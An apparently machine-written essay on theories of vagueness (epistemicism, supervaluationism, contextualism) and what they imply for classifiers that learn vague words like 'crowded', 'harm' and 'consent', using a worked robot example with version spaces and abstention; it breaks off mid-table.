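# Theories of Vagueness and the Extrapolation of Learned Concepts

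## Vague words, learned classifiers and novel inputs

A word is vague when no clear line divides the things it applies to from the things it does not. "Tall", "bald", "heap" and "crowded" are standard examples, and many words used in rules of conduct, such as "harm" and "consent", are also vague. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what, if anything, settles whether such a word applies in a doubtful case. The argument now has practical importance because engineers train computer programs to apply vague words on their own. Such a program learns from a finite set of examples that people have sorted, and then has to classify cases that nobody has sorted. Whether it can classify those cases correctly depends partly on whether a correct answer exists.

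### Borderline cases

A borderline case is one to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. A man 1.8 metres tall is a common example for "tall", and measuring him more carefully does not settle whether he is tall. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the idea its modern form in a 1902 dictionary entry, where he attributed the uncertainty to speakers' unsettled habits, not to the listener's ignorance. The range of borderline cases usually has no clear edges either, which is called higher-order vagueness.

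The condition about knowing the facts distinguishes vagueness from lack of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She calculates his body mass index, with 30 as the limit, and if she is still unsure, she checks a chart of weight for height, which may settle the question. The boy is a borderline case in the strict sense only if no possible method of inquiry could settle it. Other cases only seem impossible to settle. For example, detectives were sometimes unable to tell which of two identical twins was the murderer until they learned that twins have different fingerprints.

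Ambiguity differs from vagueness. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean a person's offspring of any age or a young human being. A speaker can resolve that ambiguity by saying which meaning was intended, but cannot remove the word's vagueness by intending it to literally mean "anyone under eighteen". Someone who believes that all bachelors are men loses no confidence on learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal, but someone who learns that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" ought to stop believing that it is seaworthy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science nonetheless classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the readings are very close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), unlike the two unrelated meanings of "bat". The classification matters little as long as one remembers that choosing between the meanings of "child" does not settle the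 borderline cases of childhood.

A general word covers many different things, but it need not be vague. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases. "Thirty-something" covers exactly the ten ages from 30 to 39, while "thirty-ish" is vague because it has borderline cases.

### The sorites

Vague words give rise to a famous argument, the sorites, which moves from a clear case to an absurd verdict by many steps, each too small to seem to matter. Its inventor was probably Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and the name comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". Applied to a hall of 100 square metres it runs as follows:

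1. With 100 people in it, the hall is crowded.
2. If the hall is crowded with *n* people in it, it is still crowded with *n* − 1.
3. Therefore the hall is crowded with nobody in it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the argument needs only a scale that determines whether the word applies, small steps along that scale, and a word that is true at one end and false at the other. Most vague words meet those conditions. The argument also works in reverse. If people enter the empty hall one at a time, the conclusion is that no number of people is a crowd.

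The obvious remedy is to reject step 2. But in classical logic, if not every such step is safe, then at least one is unsafe, so there must be a number *n* such that the hall is crowded with *n* people but not with *n* − 1. Few people believe that one person leaving can make that difference. A theory of vagueness has to explain either how there can be such a number or how to avoid that conclusion.

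### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, a message or the state of a room, and returns a label from a fixed list. In the usual method, supervised learning, people first correctly label a large set of examples. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from those labels. Given a new input, the finished program computes a score for each label, converts the scores into probabilities, and normally outputs the most probable label. With only two labels, the designer can instead set a threshold, such as "output *crowded* if its probability exceeds 0.5". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the choice of threshold depends partly on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

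A classifier learns a word from labelled examples, without a definition, and the examples don't cover every case. A novel input is one unlike those in the training data, either because it falls between them or because it differs in a respect that never varied among them. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use the term "concept extrapolation" for the ability to carry a concept safely from the narrow setting of its training to a wider one. They hold that an AI system needs this ability to act reliably in accordance with human values, because the training data will never suffice. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how data shapes what models learn, points out that behaviour outside the training data has larger consequences in more powerful systems, so the need grows with the system's abilities.

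### Three rooms

Suppose a robot has to learn the word "crowded". Its trainers show it rooms of 100 square metres, labelled "not crowded" if they hold 40 people or fewer and "crowded" if they hold 60 or more. The examples include rooms with exactly 40 and exactly 60 people, but none with a number in between. After training, the robot comes to three new rooms. The occupants of the third are telepresence robots, screens on wheels that let people elsewhere attend a meeting.

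| Room | Occupants | Floor area | People per square metre | Label from the trainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rooms | 40 people or fewer | 100 m² | 0.40 or less | not crowded |
| Training rooms | 60 people or more | 100 m² | 0.60 or more | crowded |
| Room A | 52 people | 100 m² | 0.52 | none |
| Room B | 30 people | 25 m² | 1.20 | none |
| Room C | 70 telepresence robots | 100 m² | 0 (0.70 if robots count) | none |

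Suppose the robot considers only rules of the form "a room is crowded if it holds at least *k* people", where *k* is a whole number. This *k* is the cutoff, the point at which the word starts to apply. Since a room with 40 people is not crowded and a room with 60 people is, *k* must be between 41 and 60, inclusive. All 20 of these cutoffs reproduce the trainers' labels without a mistake. Room A counts as crowded if *k* is 52 or less, which is true of 12 of the cutoffs (41 to 52) and false of the other 8 (53 to 60).

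The 20 rules make up the robot's version space, meaning all the rules in its repertoire that fit every training label. They also correspond to the 20 steps of a sorites that goes from 60 people to 40 by removing one person at a time. Each rule has its cutoff at a different step, and that step is the one that fails under the rule.

A majority vote among the rules that fit the training examples deserves little trust, because the result depends on which examples the trainers happened to choose. Vidal's *Partial Classification Example* uses such a vote with a version space of six rules, where an even split yields "unknown" and a majority of four to two yields a label. By that method, Room A, with 52 people, is crowded by twelve votes to eight. Suppose the trainers add a room with 45 people, labelled "not crowded". The 15 cutoffs from 46 to 60 remain, and only seven of them (46 to 52) make Room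 A crowded. The majority has changed, although the new example shows nothing about a room with 52 people except that a few low cutoffs are wrong.

It depends even more on the repertoire of rules. The robot considered only cutoffs, though the labels were also consistent with other rules. If it also allowed irregular rules ("crowded at 47, not at 48, crowded again at 49"), it could label the 19 headcounts from 41 to 59 in any of 2<sup>19</sup>, or 524,288, patterns, and exactly half of these make Room A crowded. artint.info's *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* makes the general point that a learner that allows every possible rule can conclude nothing about examples it has not seen. Some prior restriction is therefore unavoidable, and cutoffs are a sensible one for "crowded", since adding people never makes a room less crowded.

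Room B shows the risk of considering only rules that count heads. All 20 rules in the version space have cutoffs above 30, so they all classify Room B as not crowded. Yet 30 people in 25 square metres are as tightly packed as 120 in one of the training rooms. A rule based on people per square metre, with a cutoff anywhere from 0.41 to 0.60, fits the training labels just as well and classifies Room B as crowded. The trainers never varied the floor area, so their labels could not distinguish the two kinds of rule. Room C also raises the question of what to count. The count is zero if the rule is about people, but 70 if it is about bodies that take up floor space. Speakers may never have had to decide which they meant, a possibility that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture.

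### Answering and abstaining

An ordinary classifier gives a label to every one of these rooms. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes this as both the main function of a learned model and a drawback. The classifier can score any input, and it then picks the label with the highest score or the label for the side of the threshold where the score falls. A rule that splits the robot's gap evenly, with a cutoff of 50, labels Room A "crowded", the same output it gives for a room with 200 people.

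The alternative is abstention, an output of "no verdict" in place of a label. Hendrickx and colleagues write an abstaining model as a function *m* with two parts, a predictor *h* that supplies labels and a rejector that decides when to withhold them:

*m*(*x*) = "no verdict" if the rejector turns *x* down, and *m*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) otherwise.

They distinguish two grounds for rejecting an input. In ambiguity rejection, the model abstains where it cannot recover the true relation between inputs and labels, for example because cases with the same recorded features carry different labels. ("Ambiguity" here does not refer to words with two meanings.) In novelty rejection, it abstains because the input is too unlike the training examples. Room A could fall under either. No training room held 52 people, but if the trainers labelled fifty such rooms, they would quite possibly disagree, and rooms with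 the same recorded features would then carry different labels. Rooms B and C are cases for novelty rejection, provided that the robot records floor area and the kind of occupant. If it records only the number of people, Room B looks like any other room with 30 people in it, and the rejector cannot detect the difference.

A classifier that always abstains makes no errors but is useless, so designers must also consider coverage, the share of inputs on which a classifier gives a verdict. They can set a penalty for each error and each abstention, fix the coverage and minimize the error rate, or fix an acceptable error rate and maximize coverage. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) groups existing methods by these three approaches. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) suggests that difficult cases can be passed to a person in safety-critical work such as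 medical diagnosis.

A particularly strict policy is to answer only when every rule in the version space gives the same label. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) study this policy in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. With the robot's 20 cutoffs, the classifier would abstain from 41 people to 59 and answer everywhere else. If all headcounts from 1 to 100 were equally common, coverage would be 81 per cent. Assuming that one rule in the repertoire gives the true label of every input, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that such a classifier never errs, and that no other strategy with the same guarantee can have greater coverage. The classifier never errs because the true rule fits the training labels and therefore belongs to the version space, so any label on which all the rules agree must be correct.

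That assumption is called realizability, and the proof holds only if it is true. It fails in Room B if crowding depends on density but the repertoire contains only headcount rules. All the remaining rules then agree on "not crowded", so the strict policy gives that answer and is wrong. Adding density rules would fix this, because the version space would then split over Room B and the robot would abstain. Hendrickx and colleagues also assume that an unknown function represents the true relation between inputs and labels, although they allow it to give probabilities instead of definite labels. Because "crowded" is vague, there may be no such function for it, in which case realizability fails however many rules the repertoire contains.

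### Three theories

Epistemicists hold that "crowded" has one exact cutoff. On this view, speakers' use of the word fixes the cutoff, but nobody can discover where it is, so one of the two labels for Room A is correct and no one can know which.

Supervaluationists hold that how people use a vague word leaves open many admissible sharpenings, which are ways of making the word precise that respect its meaning and the clear cases. They count a sentence as true only if it is supertrue, meaning true on every admissible sharpening. If some sharpenings put the cutoff for "crowded" below 52 and others put it above, "Room A is crowded" is neither true nor false.

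Contextualists hold that a vague word's cutoff, and therefore its extension (the set of things it applies to), shifts with the speaker, the purpose or the conversation. A fire inspector can truthfully call Room A crowded while a concert promoter truthfully denies it, because each has a different context standard, the cutoff for that speaker and purpose.

Other theories exist, including some in which truth comes in degrees, but these three differ most sharply on what a classifier could be right or wrong about.

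### Harm and consent

The same structure appears in concepts already used to decide what people may publish and what companies may sell, where errors matter more than a robot's misjudging a room. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) observe in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that "harmful" is both ambiguous and vague. It may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even once someone has settled on emotional harm, it is often indeterminate whether a given case qualifies. Platforms nonetheless use language models to label posts under headings like "hate speech", and AI companies train models to follow principles containing words such as "biased" and "legitimate". In 2023 an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" asked ChatGPT about its whole catalogue instead of having staff read the books.

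Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model must often settle on one interpretation to be useful, but they object to verdicts that hide the doubt. A model can give borderline cases crisp labels at very large scale. Its users tend to treat these labels as final, though they usually come without the stated reasons and rights of appeal that accompany a court ruling. A model that abstained would at least let users see which cases are in doubt.

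A European Union ban on AI-generated intimate content without consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The same article of the AI Act uses both harm and consent to define what it prohibits. The bans on manipulative techniques and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities require "significant harm", according to the compliance guide *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, whereas the ban on intimate imagery requires only the absence of consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the condition that the person depicted must have given "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A violation can cost a company 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

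While lawmakers were still working on the text, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) called a precise definition of consent essential and proposed a similar list of adjectives. The list rules out many cases, such as silence, but it does not remove the vagueness. It is unclear how much a person must know for consent to be informed, and deleting minor details one at a time from a full explanation creates a sorites. "Intimate" is just as hard to define. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* reports the example of generated pictures that show Muslim women without their hijabs, which some of them may experience as a serious violation although nothing in the picture is sexually explicit. A classifier whose trainers had only nudity in mind would have much the same problem with such a picture as the robot has with Room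 B.

The three theories differ on what has gone wrong when a classifier lets through an image of someone whose consent is doubtful. For an epistemicist, the person either consented or did not, and if she did not, the classifier has made a mistake, even if nobody could have known. For a supervaluationist, if her consent is truly borderline, the classifier has missed no fact, but its designers have drawn a line that the meaning of "consent" does not settle, and they should justify where they drew it. A contextualist would ask whose standard of consent the classifier applied and whether that standard was in force for the person in the picture.

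## Epistemicism: one sharp boundary that cannot be known

Epistemicists hold that in a case of doubtful consent, the person either consented or did not. This follows from their general view about vague words. The philosopher Timothy Williamson gave the best-known defence of that view in *Vagueness* (1994). He holds that a single grain makes the difference between a heap and a non-heap, although nobody can find out which grain. On his view, step 2 of the sorites about the hall is also false at one point, and classical logic needs no revision. The philosopher Roy Sorensen accepts the same hidden cutoffs but explains our ignorance of them differently.

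MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, divides the view into three claims: every statement that uses a vague word is either true or false (bivalence), vague words have boundaries that nobody can know, and nobody can know them because of what knowledge requires. The claims need separate support, because explaining why nobody could find a cutoff gives no reason to think that one exists. Indeterminist views, as Wright (1995) calls them in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, hold instead that a vague concept really does have a blurred edge, like that of a shadow.

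### Why there would be a cutoff

The main argument comes from logic. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, sets out the two principles behind it. Applied to Room A, with its 52 people, they are:

1. The statement "Room A is crowded" is true if and only if Room A is crowded.
2. The statement "Room A is crowded" is false if and only if Room A is not crowded.

Suppose that the statement is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, the first principle implies that Room A is not crowded. Since it is not false, the second implies that it is not the case that Room A is not crowded. These conclusions contradict each other, so anyone who accepts both principles and ordinary logic must accept bivalence. Opponents must give up one of the principles or ordinary logic, and Wright rejects the argument. Dorr points out that the epistemicist could do without the notion of truth. Either Room A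 is crowded or it is not. Nobody knows that it is, and nobody knows that it is not, so there is something that nobody knows.

Williamson also imagines all-knowing, cooperative speakers who are told to say "yes" if and only if a certain pile is a heap. If they all follow this instruction, they all give the same answer, even for a borderline pile. Dorr replies that for a borderline pile it may be indeterminate whether a speaker who says "yes" has followed the instruction, so there is no reason to expect all the speakers to react alike. Likewise, an ideal panel of labellers would have to agree about Room A only if it already had a right label.

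The epistemicist's better argument may be that the alternatives have hidden boundaries too. MacFarlane, who opposes epistemicism, concedes this. If some statements are neither true nor false, there is still a smallest headcount at which "crowded" is true, and nobody knows what it is. If truth comes in degrees, there is still a hidden boundary between complete truth and slightly less. A philosopher who gives up bivalence to avoid an unknowable boundary therefore gains little, and must still explain why nobody can find the new ones. The same explanation could probably work for a single boundary.

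Critics reply that nobody can take a particular cutoff seriously. For example, it seems comical to fear that one has just become old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an answer based on betting. Suppose a man bets, for each whole number from 41 to 60, that it is not the cutoff for "crowded". If one of those numbers is the cutoff, he must lose one bet, so he should give each number some small probability. He can therefore coherently doubt each number while believing that one of them is right. The argument will not persuade anyone who denies that there is a cutoff, since that person expects to win all twenty bets.

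### How use could fix it

Many people cannot believe that casual and inconsistent talk could fix an exact cutoff for a word. Williamson answers that the cutoff depends on the whole pattern of the word's use, across many speakers and occasions, in a way too complicated to trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this dependence to the weather months ahead, which is unpredictable because tiny causes can have large effects.

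In some cases, use still favours neither answer. Williamson's solution, quoted in *The End of Vagueness* (Kerr and Scharp 2022), is to treat falsity as the default. A statement needs something to make it true, and any statement that says something but fails to be true is false. If Room A holds 52 people and the use of "crowded" is evenly balanced for a room with that many, "Room A is crowded" fails to be true and is therefore false.

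This default probably cannot settle every tie. Dorr asks about a name such as "Kilimanjaro", which refers to only one of two candidates even though speakers might stand in the same relation to both. Pairs of opposites raise a similar problem. Suppose that use leaves a post evenly balanced between "harmful" and "harmless". By the default, "this post is harmful" and "this post is harmless" are both false, which is impossible if the words are exact opposites. The default can therefore apply to only one of them, and the balance of use does not determine which. The choice would matter to a platform, because a filter built around "harmful" would publish the post and one built around "harmless" would block it.

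Williamson holds that people can understand "crowded" without knowing where it begins, because understanding a word takes only "complete induction into a practice", not knowledge of everything the practice determines. MacFarlane raises a related objection that a threshold neither speaker nor hearer could ever know does not help explain how they understand each other, since the hearer has to know what the speaker means. Given eleven apples between 52 and 92 millimetres across, a speaker may ask for "the large apple" or for "a few of the large apples", depending on the purpose, and will usually have no exact threshold in mind. An epistemicist can reply that the community fixes the threshold, whatever the speaker has in mind, but this is harder to believe the more freely speakers can change the threshold from one request to the next.

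### The margin for error

Williamson's explanation of our ignorance starts from a margin-for-error principle, on which a belief counts as knowledge only if it is also true in all sufficiently similar situations. Suppose a woman glances into a hall with 51 people in it and judges that there are at least 50. She is right, but her estimates are often wrong by five, so she could easily have formed the same belief in a hall of 48. She therefore does not know that there are at least 50.

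If she counted the people and learned that Room A holds exactly 52, she still wouldn't know whether it is crowded, and this remaining ignorance comes from vagueness. As Dorr notes, the ordinary principle cannot explain it. If 52 people in 100 square metres make a crowd, they do so in every similar situation, so the belief that they do could not easily have been false.

Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, therefore varies the meaning of "Jack is bald" and keeps the facts about Jack fixed. Had people used "bald" very slightly differently, it would have meant "bald*", which has a slightly stricter standard. Native speakers could not tell the two meanings apart. If Jack is bald but not bald*, a person who says "Jack is bald" is right by luck and does not know that Jack is bald, because the sentence could easily have meant something false.

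Suppose that the true cutoff for "crowded" is 50, and that slightly different usage could have put it anywhere from 45 to 55. Writing *n* for the number of people in a room of 100 square metres and *k* for a possible cutoff, the principle gives two conditions:

- "Crowded" is knowable only if *n* ≥ *k* for every *k* from 45 to 55, which means *n* ≥ 55.
- "Not crowded" is knowable only if *n* < *k* for every *k* from 45 to 55, which means *n* ≤ 44.

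| People in 100 m² | The truth | Can anyone know it? |
|---|---|---|
| 44 or fewer | not crowded | yes |
| 45 to 49 | not crowded | no |
| 50 to 54 | crowded | no |
| 55 or more | crowded | yes |

No one can know whether a room with 45 to 54 people is crowded. Room A's headcount is in this range, and the room is in fact crowded. Anyone who calls it crowded is therefore right, but they would have been wrong if the cutoff had been 53, 54 or 55.

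The principle also helps explain why the sorites is so persuasive. Nobody can know of any number *n* that a hall is crowded with *n* people but not with *n* − 1. Knowing the first part requires a margin, so the hall would also have to be crowded with *n* − 1 people, which would make the second part false. The hall stops being crowded at the step from 50 people to 49, but nobody can know that it stops there, so it is easy to conclude, wrongly, that there is no such step.

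How much this explains depends on how wide the margin is. Wright objects that it explains too little, because we are ignorant throughout the borderline region, not just near the supposed cutoff. Suppose slightly different usage could have moved the cutoff only to 49 or 51. Then only 49 and 50 would be unknowable, and people could know that Room A is crowded, yet they would presumably hesitate over it as much as before. Williamson needs the range of easily possible meanings to match the range of cases people are unsure about, and it is not obvious why the two should match.

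Magidor and Kearns, in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, argue against the principle itself. They describe beliefs that count as knowledge although the same words could easily have expressed something false, and they argue that even if the principle were correct, it would not follow that cutoffs are unknowable. Sorensen instead proposes that a borderline statement is true or false but nothing in the world makes it so, which would leave an investigator nothing to detect. In his reply, *Knowledge within the Margin for Error* (2007), Williamson criticizes this explanation and says that Sorensen's objections were aimed at the wrong margin-for-error principles. The disagreement matters for machine learning because, if Williamson is right, the cutoff at least depends on how people talk, which a computer can record, whereas on Sorensen's account even a complete record might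 contain no evidence of it.

### What a classifier should aim at

For an epistemicist, a classifier's label for Room A is either correct or incorrect, and its score can be read as the probability that the label is correct. Suppose a designer somehow knew that the cutoff lay between 45 and 55, and thought all eleven possible cutoffs equally likely. Eight of them are 52 or lower, so the designer would give "crowded" a probability of 8/11, or 73 per cent. But even a correct label for Room A would not be knowledge, so the classifier should present it as a guess or abstain.

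The trainers who supply the labels should be just as careful. If they label every headcount they can know, and no others, they will mark rooms up to 44 as "not crowded" and rooms from 55 as "crowded". The cutoffs from 45 to 55 then remain in the version space. Under El-Yaniv and Wiener's strict policy, the classifier answers only when all the remaining rules agree, so it abstains on headcounts from 45 to 54, exactly the ten that are unknowable. The robot's original training left it unsure about 19 headcounts, from 41 to 59, so better labels can settle nine of them but not the other ten.

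Forcing people to label doubtful cases can introduce errors. Suppose a trainer, pressed for an answer, labels a room with 48 people "crowded". Together with the original labels, this leaves only cutoffs from 41 to 48 and rules out the true one, 50. All the remaining rules classify rooms with 48 and 49 people as crowded, so even the strict policy misclassifies both without any sign of doubt. El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantee does not apply here because it requires correct labels. In practice, nobody can know that the margin runs from 45 to 54 either, so a cautious designer would let the classifier abstain over a wider range.

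### Kerr and Scharp on usage data

Williamson wrote *Vagueness* before companies began to record much of what people say and do. Kerr and Scharp argue that this record, together with machine learning, threatens the claim that cutoffs are unknowable. They find four parts in Williamson's case for that claim:

1. Nobody knows the overall pattern in which speakers use a word.
2. The pattern could easily have been slightly different, and the word's meaning with it.
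3. Nobody knows how the pattern determines a meaning.
4. The pattern includes mistakes, and nobody can reliably separate them from correct uses. Some people, for example, look thinner than they are.

Kerr and Scharp answer most of this by appealing to linguistics. Williamson supposes that very many individual uses help to fix what a word means. Linguists who construct theories of meaning rely on much narrower evidence, mainly speakers' judgements about which sentences contradict each other, mean the same or follow from each other. For example, a theory of meaning has to explain why "he buttered the bread in the kitchen" follows from "he buttered the bread in the kitchen at midnight". Kerr and Scharp conclude that linguists already know, at least in outline, how use determines meaning. They add that a few different verdicts on doubtful cases would not change a word's meaning. A change in meaning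 would take a much larger difference in use, such as a community that accepted "Heather broke the window" but not "the window broke". Occasional mistakes don't change meaning either, because people who take a window for a door still draw the right inferences about windows. The remaining obstacle is a lack of data, which data collection is removing.

An epistemicist can still defend the second point. A large change in use can change a meaning, and any large change consists of many small ones, so at least one of the small ones must change the meaning. This reasoning is sound in classical logic, but it shows only that some small changes matter. To explain why nobody can know about Room A, the epistemicist needs one of those changes to be close to the way people actually talk.

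Kerr and Scharp consider the objection that knowing the logical form of a sentence is not the same as knowing where a word's boundary lies. They reply that the linguists' theories do assign exact extensions to words. This seems to me the weakest point in their paper.

For example, the judgement that a crowded room stays crowded when more people come in is correct under all 20 of the robot's cutoffs, so it cannot help to choose between them. A theory that gives "crowded" an exact extension assumes that there is a cutoff but does not show where it is.

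Kerr and Scharp argue that boundaries are knowable by describing an imaginary app, the "Ultimate Dictionary". A user who wonders whether a wall is mauve points a phone at it, and the app takes account of the lighting and the conversation and answers that the wall is lavender. The app might work by processing language, by combining many classifiers, or by constructing theories of meaning from data, as existing programs have done with equations of motion. They thought such an app was likely in the near future. Chatbots that accept photographs now answer questions of this kind, but it is less clear that their answers reveal anything about a hidden boundary.

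Their real-world example is a program that identifies plants after training on experts' classifications. Suppose that botanists know a plant's genetics and biochemistry but not whether it is an orchid, because they don't know all the relevant facts about how people use "orchid". If the program correctly identifies it as one, Kerr and Scharp say, "orchid" has become less vague. If the botanists had instead been missing the genetic facts and found them in a laboratory, that would have been ordinary science and would not have affected vagueness. The example suits their argument because biology may help to determine what counts as an orchid, while nothing comparable determines what counts as crowded.

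Kerr and Scharp argue that the epistemicist can either say that vagueness is ending, because the ignorance that constitutes it is no longer permanent, or adopt "technological epistemicism", on which vagueness is ignorance of usage that better data and better programs can reduce. They prefer the second option. Williamson leaves some room for it by allowing that a being with much greater cognitive powers might know whether a borderline person is thin. Kerr and Scharp suspect that some borderline cases are unsettled because usage is incomplete, and others because the world itself is indeterminate, and they do not claim that technology will settle every case.

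They also doubt that people would accept an app's verdicts without reasons. SHAP, which estimates how much each input feature contributed to a classifier's output, could show a user that the wall's hue mattered more than its brightness. That might make people trust the app, but it would only explain how the app reached "lavender". An app with a slightly different boundary could give an equally good explanation for "mauve".

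### Could the data reveal a cutoff?

Suppose that researchers had perfect data. Every English speaker has judged every room of 100 square metres, and the share who call it crowded rises by five percentage points with each extra person, from zero at 40 people to 100 per cent at 60. For Room A the share is 60 per cent. To get a cutoff from these figures, the researchers still need a rule:

| Rule | Cutoff | Room A |
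|---|---|---|
| Crowded unless everyone denies it | 41 | crowded |
| Crowded if more than half say so | 51 | crowded |
| Crowded if at least three-quarters say so | 55 | not crowded |
| Crowded only if everyone says so | 60 | not crowded |

More data of the same kind would not help, because all four rules start from the same complete record. Williamson rejects both majority and unanimity as the test of truth, and says "there is no algorithm for calculating" meaning from use. Kerr and Scharp fairly complain that he never argues for this claim. Taken literally, the claim may be too strong, since a long enough table could pair every possible pattern of use with a cutoff. But nobody knows how to fill in that table, and there is no independent way to check an entry.

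Training a classifier does not avoid the problem. Kerr and Scharp imagine a program that recognizes photographs of cats correctly 95 per cent of the time, when people manage 90 per cent. We can measure this accuracy only because there is another way to find out whether a photograph shows a cat. The only way to check whether a room with 52 people is crowded is to gather more opinions. A classifier trained on the survey could predict very accurately that 60 per cent of speakers will call Room A crowded, which would be useful for many purposes, but this would be a prediction about speakers, not about whether the room is crowded. Kerr and Scharp say that any reduction in the vagueness of a single word would refute epistemicism, but the epistemicist can answer that a case that data can settle was never borderline in the strict sense.

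### Epistemicism without a cutoff

Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, argues that epistemicists have accepted two unnecessary burdens. One is having to reject the intuition that tiny changes make no difference. Watson replies that nobody perceives or imagines a change of exactly one hair or one centimetre. People do find it obvious that growing just a little does not make someone tall, but they mean this as a generalization with exceptions, like "dogs bark". A sorites argument needs a premise without exceptions, so an epistemicist can accept the intuition and still reject the argument.

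The other supposed burden is the sharp boundary itself. Watson argues that every statement can be true or false without there being a point that separates all crowded rooms from all uncrowded ones. Watson's model is a wall that fades from black to white but consists entirely of black and white dots too small to see. No line separates the black dots from the white ones, and in the grey middle they are so close together that nobody throwing a dart could know which colour it will hit. On this view, the true uses of a vague word are scattered in the same way, because meaning depends on use and people use the word erratically in doubtful cases.

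The dots replace one implausible consequence with another. If density were all that mattered, a room could stop being crowded when its density rose slightly, and become crowded again when it rose a little more. Watson points out that baldness depends on the arrangement of hair as well as the amount, but that does not explain reversals when everything else stays the same. Watson also notes that speakers judge borderline cases inconsistently, but that inconsistency is only indirect evidence about the truth.

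Watson's default is also the opposite of Williamson's. Watson imagines a jury of ideally competent speakers and counts a statement as false if they all agree that it is false, and otherwise as true. Williamson counts a statement as false when use leaves the matter open. So they would derive different labels from the same evenly divided record, even though both hold that every borderline statement is true or false.

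On Watson's view, the true rule would be one of the irregular ones that the robot excluded so that it could learn anything at all. The robot's repertoire of cutoffs would not contain that rule, so realizability would fail even though every room had a correct label. Examples from the grey region would show how often "crowded" applies at a given density, but not whether it applies to the next room. The classifier could report that frequency or abstain, but any single label it gave would be a guess.

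## Supervaluationism: correct on every admissible way of drawing the line

Supervaluationists reject Williamson and Watson's shared claim that every borderline statement is true or false. They hold that the way people use "crowded" settles many cases and leaves others open, and that there is no hidden fact about the open cases. The classic statement of the theory, Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), describes vagueness as "deficiency of meaning" and illustrates it with an invented word for numbers, "nice". Numbers above 15 are defined as nice and numbers below 13 as not nice. The definition does not cover 14, so someone who wonders whether 14 is nice has overlooked nothing.

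The robot's training labels have the same form, with 40 people or fewer labeled "not crowded" and 60 or more labeled "crowded". If the trainers had invented the word and those labels were its whole meaning, all 19 headcounts from 41 to 59 would be borderline. But "crowded" already had a meaning in English, and the labels convey only part of it, so some of the 19 may be clear cases that the trainers did not label.

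### Truth on every sharpening

A sharpening fills the gaps in a word's meaning by putting every case on one side or the other. Roberts (2013), in *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*, says an admissible sharpening must include every clear case, exclude every clear non-case, and never include one thing while excluding another that clearly fits the word better. Suppose that, for rooms of 100 square metres, the admissible sharpenings of "crowded" are the eleven cutoffs from 45 to 55 people. A supervaluationist thinks none of these is the true cutoff, while an epistemicist thinks there is one true cutoff and could use the same eleven numbers for the places where slightly different usage would have put it.

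A statement is true (supertrue) if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Room A, with 52 people, is crowded on the eight cutoffs from 45 to 52 and not crowded on the three from 53 to 55, so "Room A is crowded" is neither true nor false. The eight-to-three split does not make the statement mostly true or probably true, since only unanimity counts. Fine sees this as a refusal to be pedantic, because a vague statement can be true without the speaker choosing a precise meaning, as long as it would be true whichever admissible meaning the speaker chose.

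### Penumbral connections

Fine argues that we cannot handle borderline statements by giving them a third value, "indefinite", and working out the values of longer statements from those of their parts. If a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red and is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all indefinite. Yet "the blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both, while "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. Both join two indefinite statements with "and", so a scheme that uses only the values of the parts must give them the same value.

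Fine calls these logical relations among borderline statements penumbral connections. Some involve a single word, as in the rule that if 52 people make a crowd, so do 53. Others link different words, as in Fine's example that if sociology counts as a science, so does psychology. Supervaluationism preserves them all because each admissible sharpening settles every case of every word at once and must satisfy the connections.

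An abstaining classifier's "no verdict" works much like the third value. Suppose a program records "no verdict" for a room with 52 people and for one with 53. Those two records are not enough to establish that "the first is crowded and the second is not" is false. The program also needs the set of sharpenings, or at least the rule that adding people never makes a room less crowded.

Labels can be wrong together even when none of them is false by itself. For example, a classifier that calls 52 people a crowd and 53 not a crowd contradicts every admissible sharpening. A designer who wants an answer in every case would therefore do better to pick one sharpening and keep to it than to toss a coin for each headcount. Ten separate tosses for the headcounts from 45 to 54 can come out in 1,024 ways, and only 11 of those match a cutoff. About 99 times in 100, the robot would get labels that no admissible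 sharpening allows.

### A cutoff, but no particular cutoff

The theory's answer to the sorites also depends on looking at whole sharpenings. Three of the eleven are enough to show how it works:

| Statement about a hall of 100 m² | Cutoff 45 | Cutoff 52 | Cutoff 55 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people make it crowded | true | true | true | true |
| 52 people make it crowded | true | true | false | neither |
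| If 52 people make it crowded, so do 53 | true | true | true | true |
| 52 people make it crowded but 51 do not | false | true | false | neither |
| For some number *n*, *n* people make it crowded but *n* − 1 do not | true | true | true | true |
| Whenever *n* people make it crowded, so do *n* − 1 | false | false | false | false |

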